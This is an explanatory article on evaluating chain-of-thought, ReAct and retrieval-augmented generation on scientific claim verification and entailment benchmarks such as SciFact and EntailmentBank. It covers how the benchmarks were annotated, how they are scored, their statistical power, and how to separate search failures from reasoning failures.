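# Chain-of-thought, ReAct and retrieval augmentation on scientific reasoning benchmarks such as SciFact and EntailmentBank

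## Scientific claims, evidence and reasoning steps: what is being tested

Scientific claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a scientific claim, refutes it, or does neither. Researchers test large language models on this task because the scientific literature has grown too large for anyone to read, and because the task requires reasoning from evidence as well as recall. The usual starting point is SciFact, a benchmark that Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fact or Fiction*. It pairs 1,409 claims, mostly biomedical, with a collection of 5,183 research abstracts. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) presented a related benchmark, EntailmentBank, in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. It tests whether a system can explain an answer to a school science question by showing how simple facts combine, step by step, to reach it.

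Chain-of-thought, ReAct and retrieval-augmented generation are meant to make models better at such work. Testing whether they do takes more than running a model with and without each method and comparing the scores, and a small example shows why.

### One claim and one abstract

One SciFact claim is "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies". Its evidence is a sentence from the abstract of *Mechanisms of Life Span Extension by Rapamycin in the Fruit Fly*, a laboratory study by Bjedov, Toivonen and colleagues (2010). The sentence reports that feeding the drug rapamycin to adult *Drosophila* extended their life span, and the annotators labeled this evidence "supports".

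A system needs at least four abilities to get from the claim to the verdict. It has to find this abstract among the 5,183. It has to find the right sentence in an abstract whose six sentences all concern rapamycin or the cell pathway the drug acts on. It needs the fact that *Drosophila* is a type of fruit fly, which the sentence does not contain. And it has to judge whether longer life in treated flies supports a claim about slower aging. Longer life and slower aging are not strictly the same, but most readers would accept the step, and the annotators did. The sentence they picked is a rationale, meaning the smallest set of sentences in a document that justifies a verdict on a claim.

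Wadden and colleagues list this pair among the mistakes of VeriSci, their baseline system. VeriSci retrieved the right abstract but then either missed the sentence or gave the wrong label, and they classed the missing knowledge as science background. But a system can reach the right verdict without already knowing the background fact if it reads either the paper's title, which contains the words "Fruit Fly", or the last sentence of the abstract, which mentions "flies".

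The verdict also applies to only one abstract. Bjedov and colleagues saw no effect at the lowest dose they tried, a clear effect at three higher doses, and a larger effect in females than in males. The review *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* covers other experiments, which varied the timing of treatment. A high dose on days 0 to 10 raised the median life span of male flies from 61 to 66 days but had no significant effect on females, and the same dose on days 10 to 20 had no effect. An abstract from those experiments might well get a different label for the same claim. Wadden and colleagues labelled each pair of claim and abstract because they reasoned that calling a scientific claim true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts. A high score on SciFact is therefore a sign of skill at reading abstracts, but it doesn't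 show that a system can settle a scientific question.

### Entailment and hops

Judging support is a form of textual entailment. A text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis) if a person who reads the text would typically infer that the statement is true. This is looser than logical proof, and it runs in one direction. The sentence about feeding adult *Drosophila* entails that rapamycin can lengthen a fly's life, but the general statement does not entail that anyone fed the drug to adults. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested one verifier with each retrieved sentence as a premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The outcomes for a pair are entailment, contradiction and neutral, which correspond to "supports", "refutes" and "neither".

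EntailmentBank links such judgments together. One of its questions is why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, and the answer is that it helps them find food. Mosquitoes eat animal blood, so animals are a source of food for them, and this intermediate conclusion is needed to explain why carbon dioxide matters. The whole structure, from facts through intermediate conclusions to the answer, is an entailment tree. The rapamycin pair can be laid out the same way. The sentence from the abstract and the fact about *Drosophila* together entail that rapamycin extends the life of fruit flies, and from this a reader can infer the claim.

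A hop is one inference, or one piece of evidence, in a chain that needs several, but researchers use the word differently. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, found that some count moves between documents and others count moves between sections of one long document, and that a step of common sense may also count. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, count a hop only when a model draws evidence from a new document, however much it takes from each. The rapamycin pair needs one hop by that rule, but two if each inference counts as a hop.

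### Three things called "multi-step"

The same looseness affects the term "multi-step", which people apply to systems, to arguments and to searches.

A system is multi-step if it works in stages. VeriSci, for example, retrieves the three abstracts whose wording best matches the claim, selects sentences from them, and then assigns a label. Any of these stages can fail, but assigning the label may require only a single inference.

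An argument is multi-step if it needs several inferences, even when all the facts are given. EntailmentBank is multi-step in this sense, and in the easiest version of its task the system receives exactly the facts it needs.

In a multi-step search, the searcher must read one document before knowing what to look for in the next. Mavi and colleagues give the example of asking who was president of the United States in the year Mike Tyson announced his retirement, which requires finding the year first. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and it is still a common benchmark for methods that search.

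SciFact involves several stages but seldom requires a chain of documents. Of its 893 claims with evidence, 830 have that evidence in a single abstract, and 1,542 of its 1,645 rationales are one sentence long. SciFact is therefore a limited test of the repeated searching that can help a method on HotpotQA, and a good SciFact score is weak evidence that a model can build a long argument.

### Gold evidence, distractors and scores

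These benchmarks include gold evidence, the documents or sentences that annotators marked as sufficient for the answer. Many also contain distractors, which are plausible but unneeded documents or sentences. *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) describes a version of HotpotQA in which each question has two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. SciFact takes its distractor abstracts from papers cited in another paragraph of the article that cites the gold evidence, so they tend to be on a similar topic.

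Scoring a search takes two numbers. Suppose four abstracts in a collection bear on a claim, and a system returns five abstracts, three of which are among those four. Precision is the share of the returned items that are relevant: 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the system returned: 3/4, or 0.75. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

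F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. A system that returned all 5,183 SciFact abstracts would have perfect recall and almost no precision. The ordinary average of the two would be about 0.50, but the F1 would be about 0.0015.

F1 can be calculated the same way for verdicts, with one score for each label. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, and it matters when one label is rare. In the test set of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, only 152 of 2,035 claims are labeled "contradict". A system that never predicted "contradict" but got every other claim right would have 92.5% accuracy, but its macro-F1 could not exceed about 0.64.

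### The three methods

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has a model write intermediate reasoning before its answer, while direct answering has it give only the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) compared the two and found large gains from CoT on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which a model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and continues. Each search can therefore depend on earlier results.

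Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, wanted to supplement a model's parametric knowledge (what it can state from training alone) with text that people can inspect and replace.

Reasoning models have since blurred the first of these contrasts. Developers train them to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so a "direct" answer from one may be based on pages of hidden reasoning.

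### Why a right answer is not enough

A model that returns "supports" for the rapamycin claim may have found the abstract, picked the sentence and drawn the inference. It may also have relied on parametric knowledge instead of the documents, since rapamycin's effect on life span is well known, or only matched "rapamycin" with "life span". It may even have guessed, since a random choice among the three labels is correct a third of the time.

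Recall is the most likely of these with current models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study. GPT-5 rejected 85% of the claims with no evidence and 75% with the full study and detailed instructions. Qwen3-32B went from 82% to 73%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 77% to 45%. These drops don't show that reading studies makes models worse, because every claim is false and a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. Expert reviews of the claims are also public and may have been in the training data. A correct verdict here therefore doesn't prove that a model used the evidence. By contrast, a much smaller model that Wadden and colleagues trained on SciFact claims alone in 2020 labelled 44.5% correctly, compared with 75.7% for the same kind of model given the evidence.

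Retrieval systems can also answer correctly without the evidence. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, the system Lewis and colleagues tested still got 11.8% of the questions right on one benchmark. They counted this as an advantage, and it is one for users, but it adds noise to any measurement of the retriever.

A model's written reasoning gives some indication of whether it reached a correct answer soundly. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct HotpotQA answers from each of two methods and found invented facts or faulty reasoning behind 14% of the chain-of-thought answers and 6% of the ReAct ones. Those percentages represent seven cases and three, which are too few to establish a difference between the methods but do show that such cases occur. In a similar check on arithmetic problems, Wei and colleagues found sound reasoning behind 48 of 50 correct answers. The likely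 explanation is that faulty reasoning rarely arrives at the right number by luck but can easily arrive at the right verdict when there are only three options. If so, a correct final answer is fairly good evidence of sound reasoning in mathematics but poor evidence of it in claim verification.

Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because either retrieval or reasoning may have failed. Of the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues examined, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, and better reasoning alone would not have supplied the missing text. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, 2026) argues more generally that scores for whole retrieval systems mix reasoning with retrieval, tool choice and memorised facts. One remedy is to keep one part constant, as Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues did by retrieving five sentences per claim once and giving every model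 the same five.

### Who needs the measurement

People who build literature search tools need to know whether an error occurred because the search engine missed the right abstract or because the model misinterpreted it, since improving the wrong component won't fix the error.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) reports that researchers have tested reasoning techniques mostly on mathematics, logic and short fact verification, and that it is still unclear whether the benefits extend to scientific argument.

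Summarising medical research and standards of care is already the most common use of AI among physicians, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. A study in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), counted 271 million questions that more than 950,000 US clinicians put to one medical AI platform between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions concerned treatment and only 14% diagnosis, although most published evaluations cover diagnosis and exam questions. The study did not measure whether the answers were accurate. The accompanying editorial warned that a citation does not guarantee that the system interpreted the source correctly. This is the same problem as in the rapamycin example, but here it could affect a patient's care.

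These needs come down to three questions. Do chain-of-thought, ReAct and retrieval help a model check scientific claims and build explanations? Do any gains extend to medicine? And can reasoning be measured separately from retrieval? Otherwise, it would be hard to tell what caused a gain.

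## Choosing a benchmark: what SciFact and EntailmentBank contain and how they score

A SciFact system returns a verdict on a claim and the sentences that justify it, while an EntailmentBank system returns every inference from a set of facts to an answer. A gain on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a gain on the other. How the items were written and scored also limits what a gain can show.

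### From citation sentences to claims

Wadden and colleagues based SciFact's claims on citation sentences, which usually state what the cited paper found. They sampled articles that had been cited at least ten times and were published in well-regarded journals, including *Nature*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, and collected sentences from later papers that cited them. An annotator read each sentence in context, without reading the cited article's abstract, and wrote up to three claims based on the sentence.

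One of these sentences calls for more research on a signaling pathway in fat tissue and mentions in passing that IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic CVD. The annotator kept only the finding about IL-6 and expanded "CVD" to "cardiovascular disease." The annotators had not seen the abstracts, so they could not copy the abstracts' wording, which makes simple phrase matching less useful to a system.

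A cited article normally supports the sentence that cites it, so this procedure produces almost no refuted claims. To create some, an expert in language processing rewrote existing claims to mean the opposite, usually by reversing the direction of an effect. For example, a claim that a high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia became a claim that it raises vulnerability to severe anemia. The expert skipped claims that could only be negated with an obvious word such as "not", since a system could learn to answer "refutes" whenever it saw one. This seems to have worked, since the claim-only model scores 44.5%, only slightly better than the 41% it would get on the development set by always answering "supports".

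The refuted claims are still artificial. Most are reversed versions of findings that other scientists cited, so a model that remembers the finding can reject the claim without reading the evidence. They also don't resemble common errors in real scientific claims, such as applying a result from one group of patients to everyone.

For each citation sentence, Wadden and colleagues added five distractor abstracts, which brought the collection to 5,183. They could have used millions of articles instead, but a collection that large would contain relevant abstracts that nobody had labeled, and a system would lose points for finding them. The distractors carry less of this risk. The scientists who wrote the citation sentence knew these papers, since they cited them elsewhere in the same article, and chose not to cite them for this finding. (A later dataset, SciFact-Open, does move the task to a much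 larger literature.)

### How far the annotators agreed

Annotators then labeled each pair of claim and cited abstract, never judging claims they had written themselves. They found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts. For 232 pairs, a second annotator repeated the work independently, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

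κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who picked labels at random, using each as often as it occurs in SciFact, would agree about 35% of the time, so a kappa of 0.75 means the annotators agreed on about 84% of labels. A system that matches the official labels more often than that agrees with them better than a second expert did. Differences between systems above this level may reflect the annotators' habits more than scientific judgment. Agreement on which sentences belong to a rationale was slightly lower, with a kappa of 0.71.

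The 1,409 claims divide as follows:

| Part | Supports | Refutes | No evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 332 | 173 | 304 | 809 |
| Development | 124 | 64 | 112 | 300 |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Only the test set is balanced, so a system's accuracy can differ between the development and test sets for this reason alone. The test labels are secret. *Overview and Insights from the SCIVER Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (Wadden and Lo, 2021) describes a competition that limited each team to one submission a week to stop teams from tuning their systems to the test set. The labels were still not public when Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues ran their study in 2026, so they tested on the training claims and used the development claims to choose settings. The training and development labels have been online since 2020, so a current model may have seen them in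 training.

### Scoring one claim in two ways

SciFact has two official scores, and both are F1 scores. They differ in what they count.

The abstract-level score counts an abstract as correct if it is gold evidence for the claim, the system gives it the right label, and the sentences the system returns include at least one complete gold rationale. The system may return up to three sentences per abstract.

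The sentence-level score counts a returned sentence as correct if it belongs to a gold rationale, the system has also returned every other sentence of that rationale, and the system has labeled the abstract correctly. Returning only one sentence of a two-sentence rationale therefore earns no credit. Systems can return any number of sentences, because each extra one lowers precision.

One example claim is that antibiotic-induced changes in the gut microbiome reduce resistance against the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. Its gold abstract contains two rationales of one sentence each. The first states that antibiotics can weaken the gut's resistance to pathogens including *C. difficile*, and the second that the altered microbiome favors the bacterium's growth. Suppose a system returns this abstract with the label "supports", the first rationale and two sentences of background.

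| Score | Returned | Correct | Gold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract-level | 1 abstract | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence-level | 3 sentences | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

This output gets a perfect abstract-level score but a mediocre sentence-level score. If the system had labeled it "refutes", both scores would be zero. With the correct label but an extra sentence from a distractor abstract, the abstract-level F1 would fall to 0.67 and the sentence-level F1 to 0.33.

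SciFact's evaluation pools the counts from all claims before calculating precision and recall. If a system returns an abstract for a claim without evidence, its precision falls, but if it correctly returns nothing, the counts don't change. A system therefore earns no direct credit for correctly handling these claims, which make up a third of the test set.

The abstract-level score suits a tool whose users mainly need the right verdict with enough evidence to support it. The sentence-level score is better if users will check every sentence the tool cites. The choice seldom matters much for comparing systems, since Wadden and Lo found that the competition entries ranked similarly on both.

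Many recent studies of language models use neither score. They give the model the evidence and report accuracy or macro-F1 on the labels, as Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues did. Those numbers are usually higher because the model doesn't have to find the evidence, so they aren't comparable with the official scores.

### What kind of reasoning SciFact requires

To see what made the task hard, Wadden and colleagues examined the errors VeriSci made after retrieving the right abstract and identified five abilities the system lacked.

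Science background, such as knowing that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly, was behind the error on the rapamycin claim.

Directionality means keeping track of what goes up, what goes down and which of two groups has more. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, gives an example that a much newer model got wrong. The claim is that male prisoners have ten times the self-harm risk of female prisoners, but the evidence shows the reverse. GPT-4o detected the reversal, but a version of the small model Mistral-7B that Kumar had trained on SciFact did not, apparently because "ten times" appeared in both texts.

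Checking the claim that bariatric surgery improves the resolution of diabetes requires numerical reasoning. The evidence is a hazard ratio of 9.29 (95% confidence interval 6.84 to 12.62). The reader has to know that a ratio above 1 means diabetes resolved at a higher rate after surgery, and that an interval entirely above 1 makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Cause and effect covers reasoning about what would happen otherwise. For example, one study reports that removing a protein called MVP inhibits tumor progression. The protein therefore seems to promote tumors, which refutes a claim that it makes them less aggressive.

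Resolving coreference means working out what an expression refers to. In one rationale, for example, children in "the intervention group" developed at least as well as the others. Readers have to look elsewhere in the abstract to learn that this group ate the diet low in saturated fat that the claim is about.

The list is a good guide to what SciFact contains, although it describes the weaknesses of a 2020 system and Wadden and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred. Most of these problems arise within a sentence. Consistent with this, 94% of the rationales are a single sentence, and only 11 have as many as three. In 443 of the 995 abstracts with evidence, annotators marked two or three separate rationales, each sufficient alone, so a system can overlook one and still find another.

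SciFact is therefore mainly a test of inference within a specialized domain. Chain-of-thought could plausibly help, because even a single sentence may need several unstated inferences, as in the MVP example.

### When an empty field gives away the label

To test reasoning alone, researchers often skip the search and give the model the gold sentences. Claims without evidence need special care in this setup because they have no gold sentences, and the model can infer the answer from the empty field.

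Kumar showed that models exploit this by learning to detect when the evidence is blank. Three small language models and one older type of classifier, each trained on 1,008 SciFact examples, all had a perfect F1 on the "neither" label. Kumar then tested the same four models on HealthVer, a dataset of 14,330 pairs of health claims and evidence, in which "neither" means that the evidence is present but inconclusive. Their F1 on that label fell to between 0.3% and 27.5%.

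Kumar also ran the test in reverse, training Mistral-7B on the same number of HealthVer examples and testing it on SciFact. Its F1 on the "neither" label was 74.3%. Kumar takes this as evidence that training on sound data teaches a model to weigh evidence. But the SciFact fields were still empty, so the result may mainly show that the model usually answers "neither" when those fields are empty.

Models without special training can fail in a different way. Given the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol and no evidence, GPT-4o answered "refutes". The claim is false, but the label is wrong because the model had no evidence that refuted it.

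The problem comes more from the choice of input than from the claims, though Kumar calls it an artifact of SciFact. Wadden and colleagues partly avoided it when they trained their label model. For about half of the abstracts without evidence, they supplied the sentence most similar to the claim. A simpler remedy is to give the model the whole cited abstract for every claim, so that no part of the input is blank.

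Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues removed the SciFact claims that had no evidence and took all their "not enough evidence" examples from CliniFact, a dataset of claims from clinical research. All of their "contradict" examples come from SciFact, so a model could use differences in style between the two datasets to guess the label. They did not train their models on this mixture, which reduces that risk, but their results can't show whether a model recognizes when a SciFact abstract neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

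### How annotators built the entailment trees

EntailmentBank draws its questions from ARC, a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice questions from grade-school science. Dalvi and colleagues picked 1,840 of these at random. They combined each question with its correct answer into a single statement, the hypothesis, and three trained students wrote a tree that leads to each hypothesis.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, print a short example. The question is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the answer is more runways. The explanation uses three facts:

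1. A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
2. Airports have runways for airplanes.
3. As the number of pathways increases, congestion usually decreases.

Facts 1 and 2 give the intermediate conclusion that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. Together with fact 3, this implies that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion.

The student annotators used a drag-and-drop tool that displayed facts likely to be relevant from WorldTree V2, an existing collection of elementary science and general knowledge. Each annotator first sorted the useful facts on a worksheet, then combined them from the bottom of the tree upward, writing each intermediate conclusion and adding any missing facts. A different annotator then reviewed every step. A tree took about 20 minutes on average, and the whole dataset took about 600 hours.

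Two of the instructions matter when scoring a language model against these trees. Each step had to make only one inference, and the tree was supposed to include everything a young child would need to know. The second instruction is why the runway tree includes the fact that airports have runways. A model that skips such an obvious step may have reasoned well, but its tree won't match.

The 1,840 finished trees contain 5,881 steps, and the average tree has 3.2 steps and 7.6 nodes (facts and conclusions). The paper's introduction gives averages of 2.7 steps and 6.6 nodes, but 5,881 divided by 1,840 is 3.2. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the rest have from 3 to 17. In the test set of 340 questions, 117 trees have four steps or more. Anyone interested in long arguments should report those separately, because a system can get a high overall score by doing well on the short ones.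 When its input included distractors, the first system that Dalvi and colleagues trained got 79% of the one-step trees exactly right and none of the trees with five steps or more.

To find out what the steps involve, Dalvi and colleagues classified 100 of them:

| Type of inference | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 42% | Reflective objects reflect light, and a mirror is a reflective object, so a mirror reflects light |
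| Inference from a rule | 33% | Species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor. Horses and rhinoceroses have similar characteristics, so they might share one |
| Further specification or conjunction | 15% | Animals need warmth in winter, and thick fur keeps them warm, so thick fur can keep them warm in winter |
| Inferring a class from properties | 4% | A compound is two or more elements chemically combined. Sodium chloride is two, so it is a compound |
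| Property inheritance | 4% | Shells are usually hard, and hard things can protect, so a hard shell can protect an animal |
| Sequential inference | 3% | Transcription carries genetic information from DNA to RNA, and translation carries it on to proteins, so it flows from DNA to RNA to proteins |

(The published shares add up to 101%.) None of these steps is hard for an educated adult. The difficulty is in choosing the right facts and combining them in a workable order. SciFact is almost the opposite, because the chain is short but the single inference may require knowledge of statistics or molecular biology.

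### Scoring a tree

EntailmentBank has three tasks. In Task 1, the system receives the hypothesis and exactly the facts in the gold tree. Task 2 adds 15 to 20 distractors, and in Task 3 the system must find the facts in the full collection.

In all three, a program compares the system's tree with the gold tree. It first pairs up the intermediate conclusions. Two conclusions form a pair if they rest on the most similar sets of facts, where similarity is the number of facts that the two sets share divided by the number of different facts in both. The program then calculates four scores:

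- **Leaves:** the F1 between the facts that the system used and those in the gold tree.
- **Steps:** the F1 over steps. A step is correct only if its inputs are exactly those of the matching gold step.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** the F1 over the sentences that the system wrote. A sentence is correct if BLEURT, a model that estimates how close two sentences are in meaning, gives the pair a score above 0.28. Dalvi and colleagues chose this cut-off using pairs that people had labeled.
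- **Whole tree:** 1 if all of the above are perfect, and otherwise 0.

The program treats the gold tree as the only valid one, apart from changes in order. This is often wrong, because people can group the same facts differently. Suppose the annotator combined three facts at once, and the system took two steps:

Gold tree: fact 1 + fact 2 + fact 3 → hypothesis

System's tree: fact 1 + fact 2 → conclusion A, then conclusion A + fact 3 → hypothesis

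Both trees can be valid. The system used all three facts and no others, so it scores 100% on leaves. But neither of its two steps has the same inputs as the single gold step, so it scores 0% on steps and on the whole tree.

Correct trees often differ from the gold tree. Dalvi and colleagues read 50 of their system's Task 1 trees and judged 58% entirely correct, whereas only about 36% of the system's trees matched the gold tree. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval around 58% runs from about 44% to 71%, so the true gap could be less than ten points or more than thirty, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

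A later study, *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), supports this. It checked 100 reasoning sequences that an automatic verifier had approved. Of these, 61 produced the gold tree, 30 a different but valid tree, and 9 an invalid one. Exact matching would have counted about a third of the valid trees as failures.

The error affects comparisons as well as absolute scores because its size varies by method. A system trained on EntailmentBank learns how its annotators liked to divide an argument, while a model prompted to write a chain of thought has had much less exposure to their habits. If the trained system gets a higher steps score, it may reason better or may only match the annotators' style, and the score doesn't show which. The leaves score has less of this problem, at least in Tasks 1 and 2, where few alternative facts are available.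 For steps and whole trees, people need to read at least a sample of the outputs.

### Putting the answer options back

The hypothesis in EntailmentBank's input already contains the answer, so the original benchmark can't measure whether a model answers questions correctly. Creswell and Shanahan therefore created EntailmentBankQA, which restores the answer options from ARC to each question. A system has to choose an option and give the reasoning that leads to it. The 340 test questions, 234 from ARC's easy set and 106 from its challenge set, have four options each, so guessing gets 25%.

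This makes it possible to test whether written reasoning improves answers and whether correct answers come with valid steps. One weakness is that including the gold facts in the input can reveal the answer, because those facts explain the correct option. In the airport question, two of the three facts are about runways, and only one of the four options mentions runways. A model could choose correctly by matching that word, so an evaluation should also include a simple baseline that picks the option with the most words in common with the facts.

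The questions are also easy for current models. Hong and colleagues report that ChatGPT answered 92% of them correctly as early as December 2022. With so little room for improvement, a useful method could show almost no gain in accuracy, so the quality of the steps is now more informative than accuracy.

### How small a difference the test sets can detect

Even a well-designed benchmark can't settle a comparison if it has too few questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population of questions that someone might have asked. A score then has a standard error, which is roughly how much it would vary from one such sample to another. For an accuracy p on n questions it is

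SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 300 claims and 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/300) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 75.5% to 84.5%. At the same accuracy, the standard error rises to 3.9 points on the 106 challenge questions of EntailmentBankQA and 3.1 points on the 166 development claims that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues kept after filtering.

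The formula works for accuracy but not for F1, so Wadden and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 300 claims at random from the test set 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score each time. VeriSci's abstract-level F1 was 46.5, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points across the resampled sets. In the 2021 competition, the top two entries by abstract-level F1 scored 67.2 and 67.0, a difference too small to be meaningful on 300 claims.

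Comparing two methods on the same claims is more sensitive than comparing two separate scores, because some claims are easy for both methods and some are hard for both. The AI company Anthropic accordingly recommends analyzing the differences question by question. An invented example shows how. Suppose a model answers 300 claims directly and then again with chain-of-thought. CoT corrects 30 answers that were wrong and spoils 18 that were right, a net gain of 12 claims, or 4 points. The other 252 claims are right both times or wrong both times, and say nothing about which method is better. If CoT made no real difference, each of the 48 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, measures how far the result is from an even split:

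z = (30 − 18)/√(30 + 18) = 12/6.93 ≈ 1.73

The usual threshold is 1.96, so this result is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.5 to 8.5 points. CoT may well help here, possibly by a lot, but the data are also compatible with no gain.

This calculation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which lets us treat an average over many questions as if it followed a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the approximation is fine for thousands of questions but estimates uncertainty poorly on small, specialized benchmarks. The invented example partly supports this. The approximate p-value is 0.08, while an exact calculation with coin-flip probabilities gives 0.11. With only 48 changed answers, the exact calculation is the better choice and takes no more effort.

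In Kumar's comparison on 450 SciFact examples, the trained Mistral-7B was right and GPT-4o wrong 48 times, and the reverse happened 40 times. The McNemar test gave p = 0.46, far from significant. Kumar reports this, but the paper's abstract still presents Mistral-7B as better than GPT-4o, based on a macro-F1 of 88.4% against 85.6%. Mistral-7B's average also includes the perfect score it got from the empty fields. On "refutes", where that shortcut can't help, GPT-4o was ahead by 87.7% to 78.6%. The 450 examples come from only 300 development claims. Examples that share a claim tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than 450 separate claims would.

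If CoT changes whether an answer is correct on 16% of claims, as in the invented example, and its true benefit is 4 points, an experiment would need about 780 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the true benefit is 2 points, it would need about 3,100. The SciFact development set is too small in both cases. The training and development sets together have 1,109 claims, which is enough for the 4-point benefit, provided that nobody has used them to train the model or tune the prompt.

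Chain-of-thought adds another source of noise. When a model answers directly, an evaluator can often read the probability it assigns to each label, which removes the randomness of a single response. Anthropic points out that this doesn't work with chain-of-thought, because the final answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. Evaluators can instead generate several responses per claim and average their scores. This makes each claim's score more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on a small number of claims.

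The table below matches each question to the benchmark that is best placed to answer it.

| Question | Benchmark | What to report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model judge whether an abstract supports or refutes a claim? | SciFact, with the cited abstract supplied | Accuracy and macro-F1 on labels | Experts disagree on about one pair in six |
| Can a system also find the evidence? | SciFact, with all 5,183 abstracts | Abstract-level or sentence-level F1 | Seldom requires more than one document |
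| Can a model recognize inconclusive evidence? | HealthVer | F1 on the "neither" label | Doesn't test the search for evidence |
| Can a model build a multi-step explanation? | EntailmentBank | Leaves score, plus human ratings of steps | Many valid trees don't match the gold tree |
| Do correct answers come with valid reasoning? | EntailmentBankQA | Accuracy and step quality together | Easy questions, and the gold facts hint at the answer |
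| Can a system follow a chain of documents? | HotpotQA | Accuracy of answers and of the documents found | General knowledge, not science |

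## Separating the search for evidence from the reasoning over it

On any benchmark, a model's score depends on how much of the evidence the evaluator supplies. The main way to tell a failed search from a failed inference is to run the same items with different amounts of evidence. This works less well when the model can already answer from its training, because the items then don't properly test either search or inference.

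### Four conditions

| Condition | What the model receives | For the rapamycin claim |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | The claim alone | "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies" |
| Gold evidence | The claim and the evidence that annotators marked | Also the sentence about feeding rapamycin to *Drosophila* |
| Gold evidence with distractors | The same, mixed with plausible but unneeded text | Also several abstracts on similar topics |
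| Full corpus | The claim and a way to search | All 5,183 abstracts, unsorted |

The gap between a model's scores with no documents and with gold evidence shows how much the evidence adds to what the model can already recall or guess. It is a poor measure of reading skill, because a model that recalls 80% of the answers can gain at most 20 points, however well it reads.

Adding distractors to the gold evidence shows how much a model's performance drops when it has to pick out the useful text. Moving from there to the full corpus shows the further drop from having to find the evidence, but only if nothing else changes between the two settings, and something else usually does.

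When a model is given the gold evidence, any points it still loses come from faulty inferences, debatable gold labels or a scoring rule that rejects valid answers, rather than from search.

An easier option is to give every model the same saved search results, as Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues did. This removes differences in search between models, but not search errors. For 6% of the claims they used for tuning, the five saved sentences included no gold sentence, so no model could have checked those claims properly. Saved results also prevent a second search, which is the purpose of ReAct, so they are better suited to comparing direct answering with chain-of-thought.

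### How much of SciFact's loss comes from search

Wadden and colleagues ran VeriSci, their three-stage baseline, as built, and then with gold abstracts, gold sentences or both in place of its own choices. These are the sentence-level F1 scores:

| | VeriSci picks the sentences | Gold sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **VeriSci finds the abstracts** | 39.5 | 63.2 |
| **Gold abstracts** | 60.6 | 79.9 |

Retrieval's share of the loss depends on which stage the evaluator repairs first. Supplying gold abstracts to the original system raises its score by 60.6 − 39.5 = 21.1 points. If the system already has gold sentences for the abstracts it retrieves, supplying the missing abstracts adds only 79.9 − 63.2 = 16.7 points. Neither order is more correct, so a fair summary is the average over both orders, known in game theory as the Shapley value, which is 18.9 points for retrieval and 21.5 points for sentence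 selection. The two shares add up to the full 40.4 points between 39.5 and 79.9.

Repairing retrieval helps less after the "sentence" repair, which is odd because better search should help more when the next stage loses none of what it finds. The likely explanation is how Wadden and colleagues supplied the gold sentences. When VeriSci retrieved a wrong abstract, they supplied no sentences for it, which removed the abstract from the output. The "sentence" repair therefore also fixed some retrieval errors.

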